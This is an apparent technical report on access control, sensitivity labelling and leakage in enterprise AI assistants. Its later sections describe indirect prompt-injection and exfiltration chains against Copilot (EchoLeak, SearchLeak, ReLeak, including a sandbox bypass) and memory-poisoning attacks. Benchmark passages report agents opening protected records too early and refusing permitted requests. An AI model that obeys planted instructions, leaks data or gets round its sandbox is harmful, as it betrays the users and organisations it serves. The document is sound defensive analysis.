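A confused deputy is a program that holds authority on behalf of many parties and uses it for someone who lacks it. Agents can easily become confused deputies because they call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's, as Arceo and Narsing (2026) point out in *Securing the Agent*. An employee who cannot open the layoff folder may then ask the assistant what is in it, possibly without meaning any harm. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) calls it a "scope mismatch" when someone acting in good faith, in a legitimate workflow, reaches data outside their role.

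In Syskit's survey, 9% of organisations let agents inherit their deployer's permissions, which risks the same problem. If the head of personnel builds an assistant and shares it with all staff, it may use her permissions to read files for anyone who asks.

A simple remedy is to let the agent read a document only if both the agent and the user may do so:

allowed = P(agent, d) ∧ P(u, d)

P is the organisation's access rule, d the document, u the user, and ∧ means "and". The remedy rules out some legitimate work. For example, an assistant could no longer tell the employee the average severance payment in her department if that required reading colleagues' records.

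*AGENTCAP* (2026) proposes another way to narrow an agent's authority. It notes that an agent's credentials often stay valid for a whole session, and suggests replacing them with capabilities, an older solution to the confused deputy problem. A capability is an unforgeable token that grants one specific permission, such as reading the current severance policy. A gate outside the model checks every tool call, which also limits what an attacker can do with instructions planted in a document. In the paper's controlled scenarios, the gate blocked every unauthorised action and allowed every legitimate one.

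Deciding how narrow a permission should be is harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which record or recipient is involved, how much of the output goes back to the model, and what authority a sub-agent receives. For instance, the severance assistant may need the payroll system, but only to look up this employee's years of service. The paper recommends counting wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria.

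### Checking in the database

A database can apply the access rule during the search, so that forbidden passages never leave it. Arceo and Narsing define the passages that a secure search may return as

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

where D is the store, q the question and θ the minimum relevance.

The researchers tested the permission condition with three fictional departments (finance, engineering and legal) that shared a system but were not allowed to see each other's data. Each department had 100 documents, and users from one department asked for another's documents 300 times. Without the condition, 98–100% of the requests returned at least one forbidden passage. With it, none did. The researchers also sent 90 requests that tried to manipulate the model. Without the condition, 62–80% of these retrieved forbidden text. With it, none did, so the model had no forbidden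 text to reveal. The condition made the search about 19 milliseconds slower.

A leakage rate near 100% is unsurprising when users ask directly for unprotected documents. Most companies will have some check in place, so how often a check fails matters more. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) simulated a store with 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. When application code with simulated bugs filtered the results after the search, 0.2% of 1,000 queries leaked another tenant's documents. When the filter was part of the database query, no queries leaked documents from other tenants. In their October 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues cite this as evidence that row-level security, in which the database decides which rows a user may read, eliminates leakage between tenants.

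The experiment is weaker evidence than that suggests. The 0.2% rate represents two queries out of 1,000, and it depends on which bugs the researchers simulated. Even a system that leaks on 0.2% of queries would show no leaks in about one in seven runs of 1,000 queries. Both versions ran on PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database, so the experiment did not test a specialised vector database. The query printed in the paper also includes the tenant filter as an ordinary condition, which a programmer could forget. There is still good reason to prefer row-level security, because PostgreSQL can attach the rule to the table itself and apply it even when a query omits it.

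A database check cannot correct oversharing, and missing access records can also cause leaks. Liu and colleagues tested a system that allowed access to any document that lacked access metadata. When 12.5% of the metadata was missing, the system again copied protected text verbatim, at rates of 9.4–12.5%. Denying access instead would prevent the leak but hide harmless documents that somebody forgot to register.

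Filtering on document attributes may also cause a search to miss passages that the user is entitled to read, because such filters break the assumptions behind fast approximate indexes (*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, 2026).

### Checking after retrieval

Many systems search first and check permissions afterwards. *RAG Authorization*, from the documentation of the open-source permission system OpenFGA, describes this procedure. The retriever picks candidate documents, then the system checks whether the user may view each one and sends only the permitted ones to the model.

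Passages a user isn't allowed to see still take up places among the candidates. Arceo and Narsing measured the effect with Recall@5, the share of the relevant passages that the search returns in its top five. Nothing leaked, but recall fell from 1.000 with 100 passages in the store to 0.100 with 1,000 and 0.002 with 50,000.

Whether late permission checking is safe depends on what counts as a leak. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Namboothiri in which late checking exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries, while Arceo and Narsing found no leaks. The two studies probably count leaks at different points. Arceo and Narsing count only what the search finally returns. According to *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Namboothiri argues that permissions must be checked before any learned component, such as a reranker, is used. Unauthorised text that reaches a reranker would then be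 a leak even if the user never sees it.

*Privacy Conductor* warns that the order of results can also reveal information the user has no right to see, if a system ranks documents by their sensitive content before checking permissions. The paper's design checks permissions using only labels and relationships, and fetches the content afterwards.

### Checking at each step of a graph search

Some systems follow links from the first search results to other documents. They store people, suppliers and projects as nodes in a graph and connect them to the documents that mention them, which helps answer questions that draw on several documents. The severance policy and the layoff list might both name the law firm that handles departures, so the search can go from the policy to the law firm and then to the list. If the system checks permissions only in the initial search, it never checks whether the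 user is allowed to see the list.

*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) measures how often such links bring forbidden material into the context when nobody has planted anything.

| Collection | Permission check on the first search only | Check at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Invented company, 1,000 documents | 95% of queries | 0% |
| Enron, 50,000 emails | 69.5% | 0% |
| US company filings, 887 sections | 8.5% | 0% |

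Vector search with a permission filter leaked nothing on its own. Adding the graph caused the leak, which was worse where shared names connected more documents. The rates for the two real collections depend on boundaries drawn for the experiment. For example, the company filings are public, and Thornton treated four industry sectors as separate owners. The figures count what reaches the model's context, which is more than the model would repeat in its answer.

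Checking at every step works only if the ownership and sensitivity data are accurate. Thornton found no leakage when up to 5% of the data were wrong, but Liu and colleagues describe the same defences as vulnerable when 5–10% are wrong.

### Leaving the decision to a model

All of these checks require somebody to record who may read what. A language model could instead filter requests using a plain description of each role, which would save a lot of that work. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested such a filter, which examines both the user's request and the answer. The documents described spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, where each class of character may use only certain spells. The test included 389 requests, of which the filter was supposed to block 261.

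They compared ARBITER with a static filter that matches the user's role against each document's tags, and scored both with

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of blocked requests that should have been blocked, and recall, the share of forbidden requests that the filter blocked. Liu and colleagues report a best F1 of 0.89 for ARBITER and 0.93–0.94 for the static filter.

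The two filters differ more in leakage than in these F1 scores. With the same model writing the answers, ARBITER's recall was 0.91 and the static filter's was 0.98, so about 23 forbidden requests got past ARBITER and about five got past the static filter. Both F1 scores are also inflated because two-thirds of the requests were forbidden, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 0.80.

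Many of the static filter's errors had little to do with permissions. Sometimes the filter withheld the document it was supposed to, but the model described the spell anyway because the game was in its training data. This error should be rarer with a company's private files, but those files are rarely tagged as neatly as the game's.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested four models by giving them a role's permissions and a question about a database, to which they had to respond by writing a query or refusing. When one model made the decision and wrote the query in a single step, F1 for refusals was 0.60–0.83 on one set of databases and 0.55–0.76 on another. Having a model check the finished query in a separate step raised F1 to 0.87–0.88 and 0.82–0.85, but 5–16% of forbidden requests still got through, depending on the model and the databases. Longer and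 more complex policies made every system less reliable.

Those models are now old. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) tested much newer ones on 100 office tasks. Each task has two versions, almost always with the same request, but the company's records show that the request is permitted in only one of them. An agent passes only if it completes the permitted work and does nothing forbidden in either version, so an agent that refuses everything or obeys everything scores zero. In 42 of the tasks, even opening certain records can be a violation. For example, an agent may have to confirm that a payee has passed verification before it looks up the bank details.

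The best of the 11 model configurations, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the pairs, and Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%. Neon opened protected records too early in about a third of the forbidden versions, though it then always refused the forbidden action. Astra seldom opened records too early, but it refused 31.8% of the permitted requests. Across all models, 78.3% of the violations in forbidden versions were protected records opened too early, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had already gathered the facts.

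Zhao and Lin then wrote a second set of tasks and finalized it before running any model. In some runs they added a short checklist of the conditions to confirm, without saying whether they were met. The table shows the share of pairs passed.

| Model | Main set, reading restricted | Main set, other tasks | Second set, reading restricted | The same, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 72.2% | 50.9% | 86.1% | 100% |
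| Gemini 4 Neon | 10.3% | 94.8% | 58.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.7% | 34.9% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 1.6% | 19.5% | 30.6% | 97.2% |

The models could evidently apply the rules but often didn't look for them before opening a record. The low scores on the main set don't estimate how often agents make mistakes in practice, because the researchers chose its tasks partly by how models performed on them, and the test system carried out every call the agent made.

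Readers may also disagree about whether a premature read does harm if the agent never discloses the contents. If such reads didn't count, Neon's overall score would rise from 59.3% to 92.7%. Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may leak anything in its context, and on that assumption the reads should count.

A company that can state its conditions as precisely as the checklist does can often enforce them in software, and the checklist result suggests this would be better than relying on the model to apply them. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that permission decisions should remain deterministic and outside the language model, and the measurements support this for any rule that software can express. Some conditions are harder to express in software, such as whether a customer's consent covers a new use of her data. Zhao and Lin treat the agent's judgement as one layer alongside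 technical enforcement.

### Permissions that outlast the right

Any of these checks can be wrong if it uses old information. When the employee leaves the personnel department, the company's identity system may record the change at once, while the retrieval store keeps its own copy of who can read what. If the store updates that copy every T hours, she keeps her old access for T/2 hours on average and T hours at most. With a nightly update, the average is about 12 hours.

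Budigi and Sirigiri measured a mean gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's metadata and updating its vector. Both tables were in PostgreSQL, and one write directly followed the other, so the figure is a poor guide to the gap in a store that waits for a scheduled update. The trade site NHIMG advises checking current identity, group membership and document classification at every request. It also recommends that the index stop returning withdrawn content immediately or within a fixed time.

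An employee can also keep access to a document through a conversation. If the assistant retrieved the layoff list while the employee had permission to see it, the text may remain in the context after she loses that permission. Arceo and Narsing warn that conversations often carry text forward without checking permissions again at each turn.

Agent memory can preserve a permission for much longer. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested agents that store records of who has authorised what. A filter kept a record only if every message cited in the record came from someone with the power to grant permission. The filtered records still showed 149 of 2,772 forbidden requests (5.4%) as authorised, almost all of them in the cybersecurity scenarios. These records named the right person but misstated what the permission covered, how long it lasted or whether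 that person had withdrawn it. In 30 such cases, agents carried out 58 of 60 forbidden actions when using the faulty records and none when using accurate ones.

The assistant might likewise note that the head of personnel let this employee read the layoff list, but leave out that the permission was for one afternoon. Checking who gave permission would not reveal the error. The note needs an end date, or the assistant has to check the permission system again.

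*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* restricts notes according to who was present when they were made. A note from a private conversation with one colleague stays out of the context when another colleague joins or asks separately. For example, something the head of personnel told the assistant in confidence would not appear in a team chat. The paper adds a check that stored items are still current, because being present once does not entitle someone to see the information forever.

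Withdrawing access to the original file also doesn't affect copies. If the assistant has already summarised the layoff list in an email or a shared document, that summary has its own permissions, and restricting the folder does not change them.

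## Missing, wrong and ignored sensitivity labels

A sensitivity label could stop the assistant from putting names from the draft layoff list into a message that the head of personnel sends to all staff, which restricting the layoff folder would not do. The label works only if someone has labelled the list correctly, the label stays with the text, and the software applies a rule to it.

### From the document to the answer

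A permission links a document to the people who may read it. A label only describes the document, for instance as "confidential", and does nothing until a rule refers to it. Some rules compare the label with the reader's clearance. In the study of graph searches by Thornton, user u may read item v if

(department(v) = department(u)) ∧ (level(v) ≤ clearance(u))

Levels run from 0 (public) to 3 (restricted). Comparing departments is an ordinary permission check, and only comparing levels uses the label.

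An administrator can write a data-loss-prevention rule that names a sensitivity label. According to Microsoft, Copilot then leaves items with that label out of its responses. The rule doesn't depend on clearances, and it applies even to people who have permission to open the items themselves.

A label can trigger different rules on its way from the document to the answer:

| Place | What should happen to the label | Rule it can trigger |
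|---|---|---|
| Document | The author or a program attaches it | Encryption, or a ban on use by the assistant |
| Passage | Each passage inherits it from the document | None until the search |
| Index entry | The store keeps it beside the vector | Leave the passage out of the results |
| Output | The new text receives a label of its own | Restrict sharing, or require a person's approval |

The last step, labelling the output, is the least settled. According to Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels*, labels don't apply directly to prompts or responses, and how the output is labelled depends on the app.

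### Documents that nobody labelled

A cautious system could treat every unlabelled document, including the draft layoff list, as confidential. In a company with years of unlabelled files, this would leave the assistant with little to use. The alternative is to have software label the old files.

Searching for fixed patterns is the least resource-intensive way to identify sensitive documents. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) compares 48 such patterns, for items like card numbers and access keys, with a language model trained for the task. The patterns correctly classified 84% of documents containing credentials, but none of the confidential or medical ones. They would probably also miss a layoff list, which has no fixed pattern. The trained model correctly classified 100% of the confidential documents, 68% of the medical ones and 98% of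 the harmless ones. It may have put some of the misclassified medical documents in another sensitive category, where a rule might still protect them.

*Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested six classifiers on 16,000 US diplomatic cables that officials had labelled when they wrote them. The most accurate classifier, the language model BERT, found 86.7% of the sensitive cables, and 92.2% of the cables it flagged were sensitive.

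About half of these cables were sensitive. If only 500 of a company's 10,000 documents were sensitive, the same error rates would leave 67 of them unlabelled. The classifier would flag the other 433 along with about 770 harmless documents, so nearly two-thirds of its "sensitive" labels would be wrong.

Leftover markings can make a classifier look much better than this. Many cables had paragraphs that began with a code such as "(C)", for confidential. A simple classifier based on word counts was 99% accurate on the original cables and 86% accurate after the researchers removed such markings. The higher figure is of little use to a company because the documents it most needs to classify are unmarked.

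All six methods date from 2020 or earlier, so a current language model may well do better. BERT also processed at most 256 tokens of each cable, but half of the sensitive cables had more than 276 words, so it could easily have missed a confidential detail near the end.

Questions can also be sensitive, and they have no sensitivity labels. Byun, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise*, trained a filter to stop car engineers' confidential questions from reaching an outside language model. The filter caught 99% of confidential questions when all of them named a project. Liu and colleagues report that the share it caught fell to 74.35% when questions omitted project names.

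That figure understates the problem because it combines 101 confidential questions that named a project with 90 that did not. The filter caught 100 of the 101, which leaves only 42 caught among the other 90, or 47%. It seems to have learned to recognise project names better than confidential content. It wrongly flagged three of the 103 harmless questions.

The task is also hard for people. In the mixed test, a human expert caught 76.4% of the confidential questions, only slightly more than the filter did, and wrongly flagged 11 harmless ones.

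### Labels that are wrong

*Privacy Conductor* tests what happens when language models write the labels that a permission system relies on. The researchers invented 105 clinic documents and 24 people, from doctors to IT contractors, and decided by hand how sensitive each document was and which roles could read it. Their rules permitted 259 of the 2,520 possible requests and forbade the other 2,261. Six models then labelled the same documents, and the same permission software applied their labels.

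| Model | Sensitivity level correct | List of roles correct | Forbidden requests allowed | Permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 |
| Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 |

The models allowed 0.4–2.8% of the forbidden requests and refused 10–39% of the permitted ones. GPT-5.4 allowed the smallest share of forbidden requests, but it refused more than a third of the permitted ones.

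Every improper disclosure resulted from a wrong list of roles, not a wrong sensitivity level. A document's text is evidence of how sensitive it is, but somebody has to decide who should read it. Although a model can detect the names and payments in the draft layoff list, it cannot determine from the list whether the head of finance should have it.

The models did not make this decision consistently either. When each labelled the documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed between runs. A majority vote over the five runs did not reliably help. For Sonnet 5, the vote allowed 66 forbidden requests, more than any single run.

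One person wrote the reference labels, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. The sensitivity levels were also easier to predict than they would be in most companies. The models were given each document's type, and for 90 of the 105 documents the type alone determined the level. A table of document types would have labelled those 90 correctly, as many as the best model did. Where a company's documents are this regular, labelling by template may be cheaper and more predictable than using a model.

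People and models disagree about sensitivity even when there are only three levels. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a person and a model each rated the sensitivity of 60 office tasks as low, medium or high, and they agreed on 60% of the tasks. A review of the 24 disagreements found the person right in 17, the model right in six and one case unclear. The researchers judged the ratings too subjective to use in their measurements, largely because the boundaries of "medium" were ambiguous.

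Wrong labels matter less when another control prevents most leaks. Thornton found no leakage when random changes to sensitivity levels made up to 5% of the data wrong. Forged department labels caused no leaks either, at rates of up to 10%. These measurements therefore don't support the warning by Liu and colleagues about error rates of 5–10%.

These results do not show that labels can safely be wrong, though. The random errors left the department labels intact, and these were enough to keep other departments' documents out. The check also discarded all shared names, such as suppliers, because they had no department label. This cut the links through which documents had leaked, but it also removed 40% of the permitted items. A restricted document from the user's own department, mislabelled as public, would satisfy both conditions in the formula. The reported rate of zero may only mean that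 leaks were counted using the altered labels.

### Labels lost on the way

A correct label on a document protects its passages only if the program that splits the document copies the label to each passage. The program in Thornton's system does this, but one that extracts only the text would leave the label in the file's properties. The names in the graph have no labels, because one name may appear in both public and restricted documents.

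Inheriting the label can make the assistant withhold harmless text. If a 40-page personnel report is confidential because of one table, the assistant must also withhold its page on parking. The paragraph codes in the diplomatic cables avoid this because each paragraph keeps its own level after splitting, but someone has to assign a level to every paragraph.

Labelled attachments can also go unprotected. Microsoft warned that a preview version of Copilot's label rule would not block a labelled attachment if the email itself lacked the label.

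A summary is harder to protect because it may share no sentence with its source. Some systems compare the output with protected documents and remove matching text. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any matching run of eight words, and it stopped all copying of passages of 20 tokens or more. But someone who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a model with 8 billion parameters. The test was small, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. If the assistant writes "five people in sales will leave in March", such a filter may find nothing to remove, and the sentence will have no label unless the system assigns one.

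### Copilot and the confidential emails

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails in two Outlook folders, Sent Items and Drafts, even though the emails were correctly labelled and a rule prohibited Copilot Chat from summarising them. Microsoft tracked the fault as service advisory CW1226324.

The rule was fairly new. Microsoft introduced label rules for files in Copilot Chat in March 2025. It then announced a preview for emails in June 2025 and general release in August. The main dates of the fault come from Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) and The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*.

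| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | The date from which Microsoft later counted the problem |
| 3 February | Microsoft issues the advisory, identifies a "code issue" and starts to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the fault |
| 10 February | Microsoft reports that the fix is still rolling out |
| 18 February | Microsoft is contacting some of the affected users |
| 19 February | Microsoft expects to finish by its next update, due on 24 February |

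The two accounts differ on what happened on 21 January. Office 365 for IT Pros writes that customers first reported the problem that day, while The Stack found it unclear whether the date referred to the first reports or to a faulty software update. If customers were already reporting the problem that day, the fault may have begun earlier. The explanation "code issue" also does not make clear whether the rule had ever worked in these folders.

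The advisory attracted little attention for two weeks, until the news site BleepingComputer reported on it. The Stack suggests the wording was part of the reason, since Microsoft's first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages" and did not mention that a data-loss rule had failed.

Microsoft said that Copilot Chat could return content from confidential emails a user had written if they were in the user's Sent Items or Drafts in desktop Outlook. It said this "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It also said that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but that Copilot was supposed to exclude protected content. By the time of the statement, Microsoft had deployed a configuration update worldwide for enterprise customers.

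If this account is complete, the immediate harm was limited, because people saw summaries of emails they had written themselves. But Copilot did not follow the administrators' settings, which were unchanged, so it is an overstatement to call the data protection policies intact. Companies write such rules for content that the user may read but the assistant should not process. A summary could also end up in a shared document without the original email's label. Before releasing the statement, Microsoft had not answered The Stack's question about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations.

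A simple test can reveal this kind of fault. Office 365 for IT Pros describes sending an email labeled "Confidential" about an invented project, then asking Copilot about the project. The fix had already arrived, and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The site notes that every sent email ends up in Sent Items, which makes the folder an obvious place to test. A company could run the same check on each folder and app after every update.

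The fault is consistent with how these rules work. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot to Office Apps* (2025) explains that each app must check whether a rule exists and which labels it covers. A label therefore gives no protection in an app, or part of an app, that lacks this check. During the preview, Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot would refuse to summarise a labelled document in the chat but would summarise it if the user asked from inside the document. The 2025 extension to the Office apps was meant to close this gap.

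Even when the software works as intended, the documentation sets limits on the rule:

| Content | Does the label rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| Files in SharePoint Online and OneDrive for Business | Yes |
| Emails sent on or after 1 January 2025 | Yes |
| Emails sent earlier | No |
| Calendar invitations | No |
| Office files stored elsewhere, such as on a laptop | Originally no, but Microsoft has announced an extension |

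*DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, a notice reposted by itelio, describes the extension, which covers Word, Excel and PowerPoint. An administrator who has labelled everything "Confidential" may still not realise that the rule does not cover a confidential email from 2024.

### A sensitive answer from harmless documents

Labels can also fail when every document has the right one and all the software obeys it. Suppose the company labels three documents "internal", which lets all staff read them:

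- A room calendar shows that the personnel department has booked separate meetings with five named people on the same morning.
- A budget forecast sets aside severance pay for five people that month.
- The staff directory gives everyone's starting date.

An assistant that combines these with the severance policy could produce nearly the same list as the confidential draft, including how many weeks' pay each person would get. The combined answer is more sensitive than any of its sources, a problem known as aggregation. An employee could always have done this by hand, but only if she thought to look in all three places.

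*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) examines aggregation across several agents, each of which gives out a detail that seems harmless on its own, such as a location or a job role. Only someone who collects the answers can infer the sensitive fact. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, distinguishes this from inference, where a single response reveals enough to deduce something unseen. It concludes that, of the privacy harms it covers, aggregation is the one that controls on individual steps address least. For example, if an employee asks about the calendar one day and the budget the next, each answer can pass every check, but an agent with memory may later combine them.

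A natural rule is to give an answer the highest label among its k sources:

L(y) = max(L(d₁), …, L(dₖ))

This works for the head of personnel's message, because a draft that uses the confidential list becomes confidential too. But for the three internal documents, it gives the label "internal", which is too low.

Giving each answer the highest sensitivity label among its retrieved passages can also make the label too high. If 5% of passages are confidential and the assistant retrieves 20 for each question, about 64% of answers would be labelled confidential (1 − 0.95²⁰, assuming confidential passages turn up independently), including many that didn't use any confidential passage. Counting only the passages used in the answer would be more accurate, but the system would need a reliable way to identify them.

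Checking the finished answer can catch sensitive combinations of information that the source labels miss. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested this kind of check on agents whose memories held separate pieces of a sensitive fact. A second language model read each answer and could delete text or, if nothing useful would remain, replace the answer with a refusal. Across six memory systems, this cut the number of answers that disclosed the complete fact by about 99%.

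However, the filter received a lot of helpful information about each case: the recipient, the purpose, the permitted scope and the names of the prohibited details, though not their values. A company would have to write these down itself. For example, the personnel department could specify that any text linking a named employee to a possible dismissal is confidential, whatever its sources.

An answer should therefore carry at least the highest label among the documents it draws on, and a higher one if it contains a combination of information that the company has listed as sensitive. An answer that contains an unlisted sensitive combination will have too low a label unless a person notices and corrects it.

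## Hidden instructions in retrieved text and in agent memory

A planted severance page can make the assistant give a wrong answer, but a document that contains instructions can do more harm. If the assistant follows them, it may send the layoff list to an outsider or change a payroll record. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, doesn't require a false statement, so someone who checks the document's facts may find nothing wrong.

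### One stream for data and commands

Conventional software usually keeps its program apart from the data it works on. A payroll program that reads a name from a form stores it as a name, whatever words it contains. A language model has no such separation. It receives the question, the retrieved passages and the standing instructions as one sequence of tokens, even though they are separate terms in the function y = F(q, R(q, D), P). Markers can show where the retrieved text begins, and training can teach the model to give that text less authority, but neither guarantees that it will.

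Models often tell user input apart from external content, but they don't do it reliably, and an attacker can keep trying. Microsoft attributes the weakness to AI's "inability to distinguish between user input and external content", which is a little too strong.

If an operator forbids the assistant to follow any instruction it reads in a document, the assistant can't do some legitimate tasks. For example, the severance policy may tell managers to file a form within five days, and a manager may ask the assistant to do what the policy requires. Whether the assistant should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and whether the user wants it carried out, and the assistant can't determine either from the wording alone.

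Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the resulting failure a "scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's consent. This is the confused deputy problem again, but now the attacker only has to send an email and doesn't need an account at the company. Permission checks don't stop the attack because the assistant is working for an employee who is allowed to read the data.

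### Three conditions for a leak

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a post of the same title, names three things that together make such theft possible, and calls them the "lethal trifecta":

leak possible = (untrusted content is read) ∧ (private data is within reach) ∧ (there is a way out)

Suppose a job applicant sends the head of personnel an email with hidden instructions to leak the company's layoff list. Her AI assistant reads the email when she asks about this week's applications, and it can open the list because she can. If it can also send messages or contact an outside server, the names can leave the company. The leak requires all three conditions.

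A harmful action requires fewer conditions than a data leak. To enter a false severance figure in the payroll system, the assistant only needs to read the untrusted email and have a tool that can change the record. No private data has to leave the company, so its records may still be altered even if it has blocked every way to send data out.

### EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security companies disclosed three sets of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, each of which met all three conditions.

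Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, found the EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May. The case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a chain of bypasses that let an outsider extract data with a single email and no login. Everything in Copilot's context was at risk, including the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had fetched from the user's mailbox, files and Teams chats.

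The researchers who found EchoLeak call it a "zero-click" flaw, because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link. She did have to use Copilot, and Copilot had to retrieve the email, so the retrieval condition from the poisoning experiments applied too. Ravia's team met this condition easily, getting Copilot to retrieve the email for questions on various topics. The team could also keep Copilot from citing the email, so an employee who checked the citations would not have found it.

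TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and told customers they did not need to do anything. Ravia adds that, as far as the people who found it know, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) describes a flaw in the enterprise version of Copilot's search that put emails, including one-time login codes, calendar entries and company files at risk. An employee had to click a link once. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters that look for suspicious websites were unlikely to stop it. Strictly speaking, this was not indirect prompt injection, because the instructions came in the link itself and not in a document that Copilot retrieved, but the private data and the route by which it could leave were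 much the same.

According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, but its CVSS score was only 6.5 because the victim has to click a link.

The team behind EchoLeak, now Cato AI Labs, disclosed ReLeak on 3 December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three zero-click chains that use emails to steal data. According to the fullest press account, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), the chains differed in how they sent the data out. One used Copilot's ability to display images, another the files it creates, and the third the code it runs. Copilot runs code in a sandbox that is supposed to have no network connection, but the researchers got around this restriction.

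| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Aim Labs | Varonis Threat Labs | Cato AI Labs |
| Data at risk | Anything in Copilot's context | Emails, calendar entries and indexed files the user could open | Confidential data from emails, chats and files |
| Did the user have to click? | No | Yes, once | No |
| Microsoft's fix | Server-side, May 2025 | Server-side, by June 2026 | Server-side: code on 17 September, files on 11 November, images on 15 November 2026 |
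| Known misuse | None | None | None |

The last row deserves some caution. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected by EchoLeak, and The Next Web reports Microsoft's statement that it has no evidence of malicious use of SearchLeak. These statements carry some weight because Microsoft runs the service and can search its own records. For ReLeak, AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports only that Cato knows of no exploitation. This is weaker evidence, since a research team could easily be unaware of a theft from somebody else's mailbox. The introduction to Faisal's article says Microsoft stated that no customers were affected, but the body of the article gives only Cato's weaker statement.

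The people who found the flaws also sell security products. Their demonstrations show that theft was possible, but they did not measure how often it would have succeeded. Microsoft patched every flaw, which is better evidence that the flaws were real than the finders' accounts of their severity.

The fixes closed particular routes but left the weakness in place. Before SearchLeak, Varonis had found a similar one-click flaw, Reprompt, in the personal version of Copilot. Microsoft patched it in January 2026, but by June Varonis had shown that the same entry method worked on the enterprise version. EchoLeak and ReLeak, a year and a half apart, both began with an email that nobody opened. Faisal quotes Cato's conclusion that "too little progress has been made".

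An assistant that can create files and run code has more ways to send data out than one that only writes text. In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and two of the three ReLeak chains, the data left through Microsoft's own services. A list of approved addresses can therefore stop such leaks only if none of the approved services will forward the data.

Repairs also take time. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, so the code chain stayed open for four to seven weeks after the report and the image chain for 12 to 16 weeks. Meanwhile, customers could do little except limit what Copilot could read.

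### Notes that outlive the document

Instructions in an email can also lead the assistant to save a note in its memory. Like the outdated note about six weeks' severance, the planted note stays there after somebody deletes the email.

Researchers demonstrated attacks of this kind in 2024 and 2025. Xu and colleagues list three, AgentPoison, MINJA and MemoryGraft, which plant records in an agent's memory to influence what it later retrieves, plans or does. Their survey classifies these as knowledge poisoning because agents retrieve information from memory too. The studies tested agents that are now old, so the attacks may not work as well on those of late 2026.

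Recent evidence shows that people try to plant instructions in agent memory outside the laboratory. In February, Microsoft (2026) described companies that hide instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. When a visitor clicks, the assistant receives a request for a summary and an instruction to store a lasting preference for that company. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, and tools for making them are freely available.

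The motive is advertising, but Help Net Security's *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you* points out that a stored entry can affect later conversations on unrelated subjects, including health and finance, without the user realising. An employee who once summarised a vendor's web page might get a recommendation for that vendor months later and take it for the assistant's own assessment. Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how often an assistant stored the preference or acted on it.

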